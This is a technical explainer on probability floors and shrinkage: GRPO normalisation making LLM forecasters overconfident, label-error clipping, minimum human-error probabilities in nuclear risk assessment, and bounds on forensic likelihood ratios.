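The way software processes rewards can also cause overconfidence. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), collects several attempts at a question and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward. The standard version then divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps training steps similar in size across questions. *AlphaBet* shows that this division also changes which probability earns the best reward, extending a result that Bereket and Leskovec found for yes-or-no questions.

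Suppose an event has a true probability of 10% and the model's attempts are all close to 10%. Under any smooth proper score, a small change in the forecast changes the score nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. But the event is nine times as likely not to happen, so the upward and downward pushes balance and the forecast stays at 10%.

For the same reason, the rewards of the 16 attempts are nine times as spread out when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread cancels this difference, so each occurrence pushes the forecast up only as hard as each non-occurrence pushes it down. Non-occurrences are nine times as common, so training pushes the forecast below 10% and keeps pushing it toward zero.

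*AlphaBet* gives a general formula for large groups of attempts. If q is the true probability of an outcome and σ is the spread of rewards when that outcome happens, dividing by σ pushes the forecast toward a probability proportional to q/σ, apart from a small constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, the event's weight is 10% divided by 9 and the non-event's weight is 90% divided by 1, so the target for the event is about 1.2%. This target falls further as the forecasts fall. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

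*AlphaBet* tested this by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, with and without the division. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2 because they add up the errors for all outcomes.

| Reward | Brier score, divided | Brier score, not divided | Log score, divided | Log score, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

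The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with the division was worse than no training. With the Brier reward, the run with the division produced 121 unusable answers and the other run produced 3, which explains about half of the gap between their scores. With the log reward, unusable answers explain none of the gap. The share of questions on which the model's favourite outcome was right did not change significantly with either reward. The division mainly made the model's forecasts overconfident.

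### Correcting overconfidence during or after training

The simplest way to fix this error is to leave out the division, as *AlphaBet* and Turtel and colleagues both do. Platt scaling with a slope below 1 might correct much of the overconfidence after training, since the model still picked the right outcome about as often, but the developer would have to refit the slope for each new model.

Correcting forecasts after they are made can reduce errors with other causes by a surprising amount. The untrained model in the comparison of rewards had a calibration error of 0.11. Shifting each of the ten groups of forecasts by its average error would lower the Brier score by the average of the squares of those errors, which is at least 0.11², or about 0.012. The best training run lowered it by 0.021. So more than half of that improvement was available without training, although a correction fitted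 on other questions would do somewhat worse.

Training with the Brier reward made the model better at ranking events by likelihood. The chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't rose from 72% before training to 75% after. Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot improve this figure because it keeps forecasts in the same order.

The choice of training questions can also cause errors. Ye and colleagues leave out events for which the market was nearly certain of the right outcome, on average above about 95%, because these are too easy, but they keep events for which it was nearly certain and wrong. Suppose the market gives 98% to the likely outcome of 1,000 events, and 20 of them turn out the other way. The filter removes the 980 expected results and keeps the 20 surprises. A model trained on such a collection could learn that near-certain forecasts fail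 far more often than they do. It would then be too cautious, and a floor would make its low forecasts worse. This is a good reason to check the trained model's calibration on questions that were not filtered by outcome.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Errors in the recorded outcomes, like the clerks' in the parcel example, also make near-certain forecasts look worse than they are. Let h be the share of outcomes that someone records the wrong way round. If an event has a true probability p, the record will show it as having happened with probability

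(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = h + (1 − 2h)p

For evenly spread probabilities, the best clipping limit that Paleka and colleagues found, 2h/(1 + 2h), has a short derivation. It assumes a forecaster who knows every true probability. Suppose the software clips forecasts at t. All events with a true probability below t then get the same forecast, t. Under a proper score, the best single forecast for a group is the frequency with which the record shows its events happening. The average true probability in this group is t/2, so that frequency is h + (1 − 2h)t/2. The best limit therefore satisfies

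t = h + (1 − 2h)t/2

and solving for t gives 2h/(1 + 2h). The upper limit follows by symmetry. For an error rate of 1% the floor is 1.96%, and for 5% it is 9.1%.

Paleka and colleagues derive this result from the expected log loss of the clipped forecasts, which is ½ + h − t(1 + 2h) − ln(1 − t). The shorter derivation shows that the best limit is the same under the Brier score, even though that score is bounded.

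Without clipping, the expected loss is ½ + h. Clipping at the best limit reduces it by only 2h − ln(1 + 2h), which is about 0.0002 log units per forecast when h is 1%.

Shrinkage lowers the expected loss more than clipping does. The forecaster states h + (1 − 2h)p, which is the probability that the record will show the event happening. No other forecast can have a better expected score, because the log score is proper. These adjusted forecasts are spread evenly between h and 1 − h, and an adjusted forecast a has an expected loss of −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a). When h is 1%, the average over that range is 0.50958, compared with 0.51000 for the true probabilities and 0.50980 for clipping at the best floor. Shrinkage therefore gains about 0.00042, roughly twice as much as clipping.

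| True probability | Frequency in the record | Forecast after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.96% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 1.96% |
| 3% | 3.9% | 3% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 10% |

Clipping is almost exactly right at 1%, but it raises the smallest forecasts too far and leaves those above the limit unadjusted.

The gains are so small partly because only about 4% of forecasts fall outside the limits when true probabilities are evenly spread. If every event in a test had a true probability of 0.1%, the gain from a floor of 1.96% would be about 0.014 per forecast, about seventy times as much.

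The calculation also assumes that errors are equally common in both directions. Software that resolves questions by searching the web may miss events that happened more often than it records events that didn't. If a share h of the events that happened are recorded as not having happened, and there are no other errors, the recorded frequency is (1 − h)p. This is below the true probability, so a floor would make the score worse.

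### The event and its record

A floor chosen this way improves only the score, not the estimate of the event, as with the retailer's parcels. A system can store the original forecast and adjust it for recording errors only when calculating the score.

In some cases, a forecast should predict the recorded outcome, even if the record may be wrong. Polymarket contracts pay according to how the market resolves, and Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. Traders should therefore include the chance of a wrong resolution in the price.

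Training on faulty records creates a kind of floor without anyone adding one. A model that learns perfectly from records with a 1% error rate will give 1.1% to events that have a 0.1% chance, and it will never go below 1%. A user who wants the probability of the event would have to reverse the adjustment:

p = (a − h)/(1 − 2h)

where a is the model's forecast. A forecast of 1.5% then becomes about 0.5%. But this works only if the user knows h very precisely. If the error rate is really 0.5%, the answer is about 1%, and if it is 1.5%, the answer is zero. Rechecking the outcomes before training is therefore a much better way to get reliable small probabilities than correcting for the errors later.

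### When the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue for a limit that does apply to the event itself. They discuss calculations that give a tiny probability to a disaster, such as the destruction of the Earth by the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Their formula is equivalent to the one given earlier for fallible reasoning:

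(1 − w)r + wg

The calculation gives only r, the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The total chance of disaster is at least wg, where w is the chance that the argument is flawed and g is the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and a flawed one leaves a one-in-a-thousand risk. The total is then about one in a million. Making the calculation more precise will barely lower that total, but finding flaws in the argument or finding a second argument can lower it more.

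This is a strong objection to quoting one in a billion as the final answer, but it does not justify any fixed floor, because w and g vary from case to case. In this example the bound is ten thousand times lower than 1%. Adding a second, independent argument for safety would reduce the chance that all the arguments are flawed from one in a thousand to one in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same assumption would offer much less protection.

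When an argument is flawed, the risk may be either higher or lower than calculated. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of 1% but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is only 0.1% if it is. The overall risk is then 0.91%. Using a floor means assuming that mistakes make small probabilities too small, which is plausible for one in a billion but less obvious for 1%.

Reasoning failures lead to the same formula as recording errors. If a forecaster's reasoning fails in a share 2h of cases, and the event then has a 50% chance of happening, the total probability is (1 − 2h)p + 2h × 50%, or h + (1 − 2h)p. Reasoning that fails 2% of the time therefore has the same effect on the recorded frequency as recording 1% of outcomes wrongly, and no one can use a score to distinguish the two.

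An evaluator can check the outcomes to tell whether the forecasts were too low or the records were wrong. Suppose a system gives 0.1% to each of 10,000 events, and about 110 are recorded as happening instead of the expected 10. The evaluator needs to recheck only those 110 cases. If about 100 turn out to be recording errors, the forecasts were right and the records need fixing. If nearly all 110 events really happened, the forecasts were too low, and a floor near 1% would bring them close to the true frequency.

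## Nuclear safety: minimum values for combined human errors

Nuclear engineers have to calculate their smallest probabilities and can seldom check them against outcomes, because the accidents they study almost never happen. Since 2005, many of them have applied a minimum value to the calculated probability that a plant's operators make several mistakes in the same accident.

The calculation is part of probabilistic risk assessment, which models the ways an accident could damage a reactor's core. Each combination starts with an initiating event and lists the failures that would have to follow. The software multiplies the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of those failures, then adds the results for all combinations.

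Suppose a plant loses its normal supply of cooling water once in 100 years. The core is then in danger only if the operators fail to start the backup supply, fail to restore the main one and fail to cool the core by a third method. If each error has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in a billion. The model would predict one such accident in 100 billion years, about seven times the age of the universe.

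However, errors in the same accident are often dependent, meaning that one error changes the probability of another. A crew that believes the backup supply is already running may make all three mistakes for the same reason. The joint human error probability is the probability that all the errors in a combination occur, accounting for dependence. For two errors, it is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) attributes dependence between major tasks to a misunderstanding of the accident that persists from one task to the next. A new alarm or a fresh crew can correct the misunderstanding.

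A 1983 handbook gives a common method for estimating dependence, and its rules appear in Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), *Statistical Evidence of Minimum Human Error Probability for a Single Emergency Event*. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, and a formula gives the probability of the next error, where p is that error's probability on its own. The last column shows the result of using the same level at each step of the example.

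| Dependence | Probability of the next error | All three errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1 in 1 billion |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 1 in 385,000 |
| Medium | (1 + 6p)/7 | 1 in 48,000 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even low dependence makes the combination about 2,600 times as likely as it would be with no dependence. A floor of 1 in 100,000 would change only the first two rows, so it would mainly raise the estimates of analysts who find little or no dependence.

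### Where the numbers came from

The joint floor dates from a 2005 guide to good practice published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The guide suggested that the joint probability should not fall below about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, unless the analyst could justify a lower value, because analysts cannot easily rule out causes they have not modelled, "even a heart attack". Whaley and colleagues consulted the people who wrote the guide and learned that the value was mainly meant to make analysts consider dependence, not to set a hard limit. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) reports that many users treated it as a hard limit anyway.

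Whaley and colleagues also recommend a floor of 0.00001 for the probability of a single error in SPAR-H, the NRC's method for estimating human error. They estimate that men aged 40 to 50 die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, and they argue that an error probability of one in a million is not credible if the operator is as likely to die of a heart attack.

This is a good argument against ignoring rare causes, but a poor way to choose a number. One in a million per hour is almost 0.9% a year, which seems high for men in their forties. The risk also depends on how long the task takes. And a control room has several operators, so a colleague could take over.

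The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, proposed floors that vary with the situation. The table summarizes the main ones from EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010).

| Situation | Floor |
|---|---|
| One simple task, with little time or possible distractions | 0.0001 |
| One familiar task, with plenty of time and a low workload | 0.00001 |
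| The same, with far more time and many signs that action is needed | 0.000001 |
| Several errors with low dependence | 0.00001 |
| Several errors with very low dependence | 0.000001 |
| Several independent errors | None |

EPRI set the highest value somewhat below the typical failure probability of equipment. For several errors, dependence is very low rather than low if an alarm alerts the crew that the second action is needed, which lowers the minimum value tenfold.

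None of these numbers came from data on accidents. EPRI writes that earlier limits on single errors reflected their authors' judgment and that none was "grounded on objective evidence". Presley and colleagues write that 0.00001 and 0.000001 have no particular technical basis but are convenient because they match common decision thresholds.

Of six American utilities that answered EPRI's informal survey, three set no minimum for the joint probability of combined errors, and the other three used minimums between 0.0000005 and 0.00001. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the current handbook for its own analysts, recommends a minimum of 0.00001 for both single and joint errors. Analysts may use a lower joint value if they document a good reason to expect little or no dependence between the errors. The NRC also questions plants about low values. *Response to Request for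 Additional Information* records an exchange in which the agency asked a plant to justify every joint probability below 0.000001.

### Testing the floor in a simulator

Kim and colleagues wrote that objective evidence for the minimum values was scarce, and tried to supply some. They studied licensed crews in 107 simulated emergencies at the APR1400, a Korean reactor. They looked for mistakes that most methods leave out, in which operators use equipment their procedure doesn't mention. Two such actions impaired the plant's safety functions. In one, the crew wrongly stopped a pump that was injecting water into the reactor. In the other, the crew opened a valve connected to a damaged steam generator.

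From these two errors, the researchers estimated a normal rate of 0.00044 per minute. They then allowed for three chances to correct an error. They assumed that the crew would miss half of its own errors, that an adviser who checks the plant every 15 minutes would miss 5% of the rest, and that the next shift would miss 3.4% of what remained. The rate of uncorrected errors is then

0.00044 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.034 ≈ 0.00000038 per minute

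This gives a minimum error probability of about 0.000011 for a 30-minute task, which is very close to the usual floor, and about 0.000023 for a 60-minute task.

The match holds only if the crew has more than eight hours to spare, so that a new shift can catch the error. If the crew has between 30 minutes and eight hours to spare, the same calculation gives 0.00033 for a 30-minute task, which is 33 times the usual floor.

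The normal rate also seems to rest on a single error. The statistical model gives a rate 26 times higher for crews with no commercial experience who face conflicting goals. The two rates imply that the 2,362 minutes of observation included one error in about 90 minutes under those conditions and one in the remaining 2,270 or so. With only one error counted, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fortieth of the estimate to nearly six times the estimate. That uncertainty alone means the minimum could be anywhere from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 16,000.

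Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data are too sparse for firm conclusions and that the handbook rules they used for two of the three corrections have little empirical support. They also count every harmful unprescribed action as a failure of the required task, which may be too pessimistic. Their study concerns single tasks, so it provides no direct evidence for a joint floor. It is still useful because it shows which quantities matter, especially the time available for someone else to notice the mistake.

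### Two hundred combinations at the floor

Presley and colleagues acknowledge serious arguments for joint floors. Analysts vary in how well they assess dependence, and if they give a combination of errors too low a probability, it can disappear from the results because the software drops very unlikely combinations to save time. Some causes of error, such as a poor safety culture, are also hard to model. In one review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most involved 6 to 12 small failures that mattered only in combination.

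But a plant model can contain thousands of combinations, and applying the same floor to each can distort the total. Suppose 203 combinations of operator errors could damage the core after a loss of cooling water. Three reflect real weaknesses in training and have probabilities of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00005. Of the other 200, half have a probability of 1 in 10 million each and half 1 in a billion each. The table gives the expected number of damaged cores per million losses of cooling water, approximated by adding the probabilities.

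| Combinations | No floor | Floor of 0.00001 on each |
|---|---|---|
| Three with real weaknesses | 450 | 450 |
| 100 at 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 at 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 460 | 2,450 |

The floor multiplies the total risk by more than five. The 200 unlikely combinations account for 82% of the total instead of 2%, and they all tie for fourth place, although half of them are a hundred times as likely as the other half.

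This makes the model a poor guide to what the plant should fix. Halving the probability of the worst combination through better training would reduce the total by 33% without the floor, but by only 6% with it. The floor can also hide a new problem. If a badly written procedure made one of the 1-in-10-million combinations fifty times as likely, its probability would still be below the floor, so the model would show no change.

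Much of the increase comes from counting the same cause many times. Presley and colleagues illustrate this with two combinations that share two of their three errors. A floor of 0.00001 on each gives a total of 0.00002. But if the floor stands for one cause, such as an operator's heart attack, that cause produces both combinations, and the total should be 0.00001. In the larger example, the model counts that cause 200 times.

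They describe two further drawbacks. At some plants, a floor makes the calculation take much longer even when it barely changes the total, partly because it lifts combinations above the level at which the software would have dropped them. The floor also doesn't show operators what to improve, since it stands for unknown causes. A training manager can't tell from a result of "0.00001, from the floor" whether to add an alarm, rewrite a procedure or practise a task more often.

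The distortion is worst at the safest plants. EPRI points out that some European plants have an extra set of safety systems in a protected bunker. Equipment failures at these plants add so little to the calculated risk that human-error floors are likely to be among its largest contributors.

Floors have also changed regulatory decisions. The NRC grades inspection findings by color, from green for very low risk through white and yellow to red. The boundary between green and white is an added risk of one in a million per year. EPRI reports that a floor of 0.00001 moved some findings from green to white, a particular problem when the reactor was shut down. If an operator's mistake has already started the event, the floor is not multiplied by the small probability of an initiating event. The floor alone can then exceed the boundary even though the calculated probability is below it, as in the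 parcel insurance example.

### Modelling known causes and adding unknown causes once

EPRI completed a different method in 2025. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, explain how it divides the causes of each operator error into three parts. One belongs to that error alone, one is a known cause that it shares with related errors, and one is an unknown cause that it shares with almost every operator error after an accident begins. For three related errors, the joint probability is approximately

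p₁p₂p₃ + k + u

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the separate causes, k is the probability of the known shared cause, and u is the probability of the unknown shared cause. The term u replaces the floor as the lower limit on the joint probability, much as the chance of a flawed argument limits how small the estimated risk from a particle collider can be.

Unlike separate floors, u is a single event that appears in many places, so the software counts it only once. In the example with 203 combinations, a u of 0.00001 would raise the total from 460 to about 470 per million, compared with 2,450 for separate floors. The three real weaknesses would still account for most of the risk, and the other combinations would keep their order. The bad procedure would also be visible as an increase of about 5 per million.

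This assumes that the unknown causes are shared. If each of the 200 combinations had its own unknown cause with a probability of 0.00001, then 2,450 would be about right and the single term would be far too small. Presley and colleagues describe the old floor as covering an unspecified mix of shared and separate causes, so the correct total probably lies between the two.

Thornsbury and colleagues show how to treat known causes, using the example of seven operator actions that protect the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps. The operators have 10 to 30 minutes for each action, and the separate error probabilities range from 0.06% to 3.5%. If all seven errors were independent, the probability of making them all would be below 1 in a quadrillion. The analysts looked for causes that could defeat all seven actions, such as a faulty instrument or a skipped step in a procedure, and found no credible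 ones. They then added a cause that the standard checklist leaves out: a crew so busy with another problem that it neglects the seals, as happened during a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant.

The analysts gave this cause a probability of 0.0005, fifty times the usual floor. If they had wrongly treated the errors as independent, the floor would therefore have been much too low to correct the mistake. The older dependence levels would probably have prevented it. Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* that those levels give probabilities between 0.000465 and 0.017 for combinations of these errors, so the new method is often less cautious than the older levels.

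The figure of 0.0005 also has a weak basis. The derivation starts from EPRI's 2010 floor of 0.00001, which the new method raises to 0.00005 because the uncertainty is large, and multiplies the result by ten because extra staff may not arrive within an hour. A second approach gave 0.00014. The new method has improved how the model combines shared causes, but has done less to establish how likely those causes are.

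Gunter and colleagues, who developed the method, report from pilot studies that it shortens calculations and removes "noise" that can hide important contributors. Peer reviewers in 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for better documentation of the technical basis. Two utilities are running their own pilots this year.

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out the NRC's method for analyzing known causes of dependence between errors. The analyst takes two errors at a time and checks whether the tasks share equipment or function, timing, personnel, location, or procedure. For each shared feature, the analyst considers how the first error could make the second task harder. A relevant success between the two errors removes the dependence.

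In the quicker version of the method, each remaining cause i gets a probability dᵢ. If the second error has a probability of p on its own, its probability after the first error is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

Suppose p is 0.1%, a shortage of staff adds a cause with a probability of 5%, and a confusing procedure adds one of 1%. The second error then has a probability of about 6%. If the plant removes the first cause by bringing in more staff, the probability falls to 1.1%. The plant can use this calculation to see which change would help most, which it can't do with a floor.

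IDHEAS-DEP has no term for unknown causes. Kichline and colleagues say that a minimum joint probability may still apply after the analysis, but do not explain how to apply it. An analyst who adds a separate floor to every combination can therefore bring back the double counting.

Presley and colleagues offer a simpler remedy for plants that keep their existing models. The analyst calculates the risk first without a floor, then again with a floor on every combination. If both results lead to the same decision, the analyst can stop. In the example, with one loss of cooling water per 100 years, the two results are 4.6 and 24.5 damaged cores per million years. Both are acceptable if the limit is 100 per million years. If the limit is 10, the decision depends on the floor, and the analyst has to examine the combinations that the floor raised. The base model keeps its original probabilities, so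 the test doesn't change the ranking.

Multiplying an AI model's forecasts for several steps in a chain can repeat the mistake in the risk model, which is to treat the steps as independent. The remedy is again to use the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and to count the chance of a shared misreading once. The nuclear values do not apply to AI models because they are judgments about trained crews. A record of resolved questions can show how often an AI model's errors occur together.

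## Forensic science: limits on the strength of computed evidence

The nuclear industry chose its floors by judgment, but forensic scientists can calculate a limit on the likelihood ratio, a number used in court to express how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another. They calculate the limit from test results, so it loosens as a laboratory collects more data.

Suppose police find a glass fragment on a suspect's jacket, and its chemical composition closely matches that of a window broken in a burglary. A match this close would occur 80% of the time if the fragment came from that window and 0.4% of the time if it came from other glass. The likelihood ratio is 80/0.4, or 200. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, and a ratio below 1 favours a different source.

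The court multiplies its existing odds by this ratio. If the other evidence makes the odds 1 to 50 that the fragment came from the window, the glass raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Vergeer (2023), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, describes a division of roles in which the expert supplies the ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. Unlike a probability floor, a limit on the ratio therefore restricts how far one piece of evidence can move the odds, but not where they end up.

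### Where the enormous ratios come from

Software now calculates many forensic likelihood ratios. For example, *Performance Study of a Score-based Likelihood Ratio System for Forensic Fingermark Comparison* (Leegwater, Meuwly and colleagues) tested a system for marks with only 6 to 11 minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits.

Such a system first scores each comparison. The score should be higher when the two samples are more alike and when the features they share are rare. The system then converts the score to a ratio, using pairs of samples whose origins the laboratory knows. A common method is to fit one curve to the scores of same-source pairs and another to the scores of different-source pairs. The ratio is the height of the first curve at the comparison's score divided by the height of the second at the same score.

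Morrison and Poh (2018), in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, use two bell curves of scores to illustrate what goes wrong. The curves are centred at +1 for same-source pairs and −1 for different-source pairs, each with a standard deviation of 1. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is twice the score, so a score of 1 gives a ratio of about 7 and a score of 5 gives about 22,000. The figure of 22,000 depends on how often different-source pairs score near 5, which is six standard deviations above their average. A laboratory that fitted the curve to ten pairs has no data near that score, so the figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

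In a real case, experts had to assess which of two sisters had spoken on a mobile phone recording. They had five recordings of each sister. The bell curves gave a ratio of about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ in favour of the younger sister, but ten recordings are too few to support a ratio that large.

Smoothed curves can also produce extreme likelihood ratios where there is little data. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* (Guo, Li and Tang, 2026) describes a system that computes a likelihood ratio for whether an image is fake. Its scores clustered around 0.4 for real images and 0.6 for fakes, with few in between. A smoothing method filled the gap with small estimated densities, and some of the resulting ratios were as high as 10 billion.

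### Finding the limit that the data support

Vergeer, van Es and colleagues proposed the empirical lower and upper bounds method in 2016. It cuts off likelihood ratios at the point where relying on them could be worse than ignoring the evidence.

Suppose a court will accept that two samples share a source only if the ratio is above a threshold t. As with insurance for the parcel, the threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes, and here also on the prior odds. If we count the cost of wrongly rejecting every same-source pair as 1, the expected cost of using the system is

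M + tF

Here M is the share of same-source pairs with ratios at or below t, and F is the share of different-source pairs with ratios above t. A court that ignored the evidence would treat every ratio as 1. With t above 1 it would reject every pair, at a cost of 1. The system is therefore worth using at that threshold only if M + tF is below 1, which means

t < (1 − M)/F

In other words, ratios above t must be more than t times as common among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs.

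If no different-source pair in the test had a ratio above t, F would be zero and any t would pass. To prevent this, the method adds one invented misleading result to each group. The upper limit is the highest threshold that still passes.

Suppose a laboratory tests its glass software on 200 same-source pairs and 300 different-source pairs. In the table, M and F include the invented results, so at a threshold of 250, M is 21/201 and F is 1/301.

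| Threshold t | Same-source pairs at or below t | Different-source pairs above t | M | tF | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.133 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 14 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.332 | 0.41 |
| 250 | 20 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.831 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 0.204 | 3.322 | 3.53 |

If no more same-source pairs lie just above 250, the cost reaches 1 at a threshold of about 270. The laboratory then reports 270 whenever the software gives a higher value, even 300 million.

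The lower limit comes from the reverse comparison and depends mainly on the number of same-source pairs. If none of the 200 same-source pairs has a ratio at or below the limit, and 271 of the 300 different-source pairs do, the limit is (1/201)/(271/301), or about 1/181.

More data widen the limits. Suppose the laboratory tests 2,000 same-source and 3,000 different-source pairs, and again finds no misleading ratios near the limit. If 500 of the same-source pairs have ratios at or below that limit, the upper limit is 3,001 × 1,500/2,001, or about 2,250. But if one different-source pair gets a ratio of 5,000, F doubles and the limit falls to roughly 1,200. In the sisters' case, with five recordings of each and no overlap between them, the limit is 6 × 5/6, or 5.

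Adding one invented result is a mild precaution. If 300 comparisons produce no misleading ratio, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the rate of misleading ratios is below 1%. Using 1% for F instead of 1/301 would lower the first limit from 270 to about 90.

The method also treats every comparison as separate evidence. One of Morrison and Poh's tests used 9,720 different-speaker comparisons from only 61 speakers, so each speaker appeared in about 319 of them. One unusual voice could produce many misleading ratios, and a test without such a voice could make the system look much safer than it is.

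The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror* module is an open implementation of the method. A laboratory supplies ratios from pairs with known origins. The software first changes ratios of zero and infinity to 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹. It then tries thresholds in steps of 0.01 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, about 2.3% apart, and adds one misleading result to each group unless the user chooses another number. It clips any ratio outside the resulting limits. If it cannot calculate limits, it returns none, so a laboratory has to check for that before using the output.

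The same test works on AI forecasts if we divide the odds of each forecast by the base-rate odds. On KalshiBench, 40% of events happened, so a forecast of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 1/6. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability below 10% to 7 of about 120 events that happened and 29 of about 180 that did not. With the invented result included, these forecasts were 0.41 times as common among events that happened as among those that did not. Claude's record therefore does not support forecasts of 10%, which would require a figure below 1/6.

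At the same base rate, a test would need about 825 questions to support forecasts of 1%, even if the system gave 1% or less to a fifth of the events that did not happen and to none of the events that did. The test would then contain only about 99 such forecasts without a failure, which would be too few under the rule of three.

### Three remedies compared

Morrison and Poh compared the bounds with two methods that shrink ratios toward 1.

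The Bayesian method allows for uncertainty about the average and spread of each bell curve. It starts from uninformative priors, which favour no particular values, and averages over the values that fit the data. When data are scarce, the resulting curves are wider and flatter than the originals, so the ratios are closer to 1. With more data, the curves approach the originals.

Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a + b × score, without using bell curves. It finds the a and b that best separate the known pairs, much as Platt scaling does for forecasts. Morrison and Poh regularize it by adding invented data. At every real score they place one same-source result and one different-source result, with small weights that add up to five real data points. These results imply that the score is uninformative, so they pull b toward zero. Their influence fades as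 the amount of real data grows.

The table shows the sisters' recordings. All the ratios are in favour of the sister named.

| Recording | Bell curves | Bayesian | Bell curves with bounds | Regularized regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder sister, weakest result | 2 × 10⁸ | 25 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Elder sister, strongest result | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 4,876 | 5 | 9.6 |
| Unknown speaker, for the younger sister | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2,439 | 5 | 4.6 |

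The bounds make the evidence from the first two recordings look equally strong, while regularized regression preserves their ranking. Both methods give values that seem reasonable for ten recordings, but two of the three Bayesian ratios are still in the thousands.

Morrison and Poh then simulated 1,000 sets of training data for each of four conditions, with 10 or 100 scores per group and two degrees of separation between the groups. The Bayesian method was the most accurate or close to it in every condition, and the bounds were usually the least accurate. But the scores were drawn from bell curves, which favoured the Bayesian method. That method also overstated the evidence in a substantial share of the small samples, while regularized regression almost never did.

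They also tested the methods on real voices, faces and glass. The measure was the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define as

½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-source pairs]

This measure is the negative log score, in bits, of a court that starts from even odds. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 scores 1.

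| Data | Bell curves | Bayesian | Bell curves with bounds | Ordinary regression | Regularized regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices, system A | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.412 | 0.413 | 0.430 |
| Voices, system B | 0.357 | 0.374 | 0.361 | 0.261 | 0.290 |
| Faces, system A | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.206 | 0.169 | 0.181 |
| Faces, system B | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
| Glass | 0.391 | 0.413 | 0.389 | 0.021 | 0.104 |

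Morrison and Poh prefer regularized regression. It doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, which is uncommon in practice, and it gives ratios of a defensible size when there is little data. It also avoids what they call the cliff edge of the bounds, where the ratio suddenly stops rising however high the score. The Bayesian method can give a weaker ratio to a more extreme score.

Regularized regression has a lower cost than the bounds in four of the five rows, but this does not show that shrinkage works better than clipping, because the bounds were applied to the bell curves, which fit most of these data badly. The bounds lowered the cost of the bell curves in three rows and raised it by at most 0.004 in the other two. Regularization raised the cost of ordinary regression in all five rows, by 0.011 to 0.083.

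Morrison and Poh did not apply the bounds to ordinary regression, which would have been a fairer test. The closest result comes from a version of the glass data that included some extremely low scores. A bounded model designed for those data had a cost of 0.009, compared with 0.007 for ordinary regression and 0.111 for regularized regression. Applying bounds to a model that fits well can therefore reduce its performance very little.

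The weight of five data points was also arbitrary, and Morrison and Poh thought afterwards that it might have been too high. They did not rerun the tests with a smaller weight, because they advise against changing it after seeing the results. They also point out that Cllr includes no extra penalty for overstating evidence, which courts may consider worse than understating it.

These results favour shrinkage when a laboratory has only a handful of samples, because every ratio is then uncertain and a limit of 5 discards most of the information. With hundreds or thousands of comparisons, ratios in the middle of the range need little correction, so limiting the extremes does less damage than shrinking every ratio.

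### What a limit costs in court

A limit on the likelihood ratio can understate very strong evidence. Suppose the odds that a sample came from the suspect are 1 to 10,000 before the comparison, and the correct likelihood ratio is one million. The odds should become 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the ratio is limited to 270, the probability is only 2.6%.

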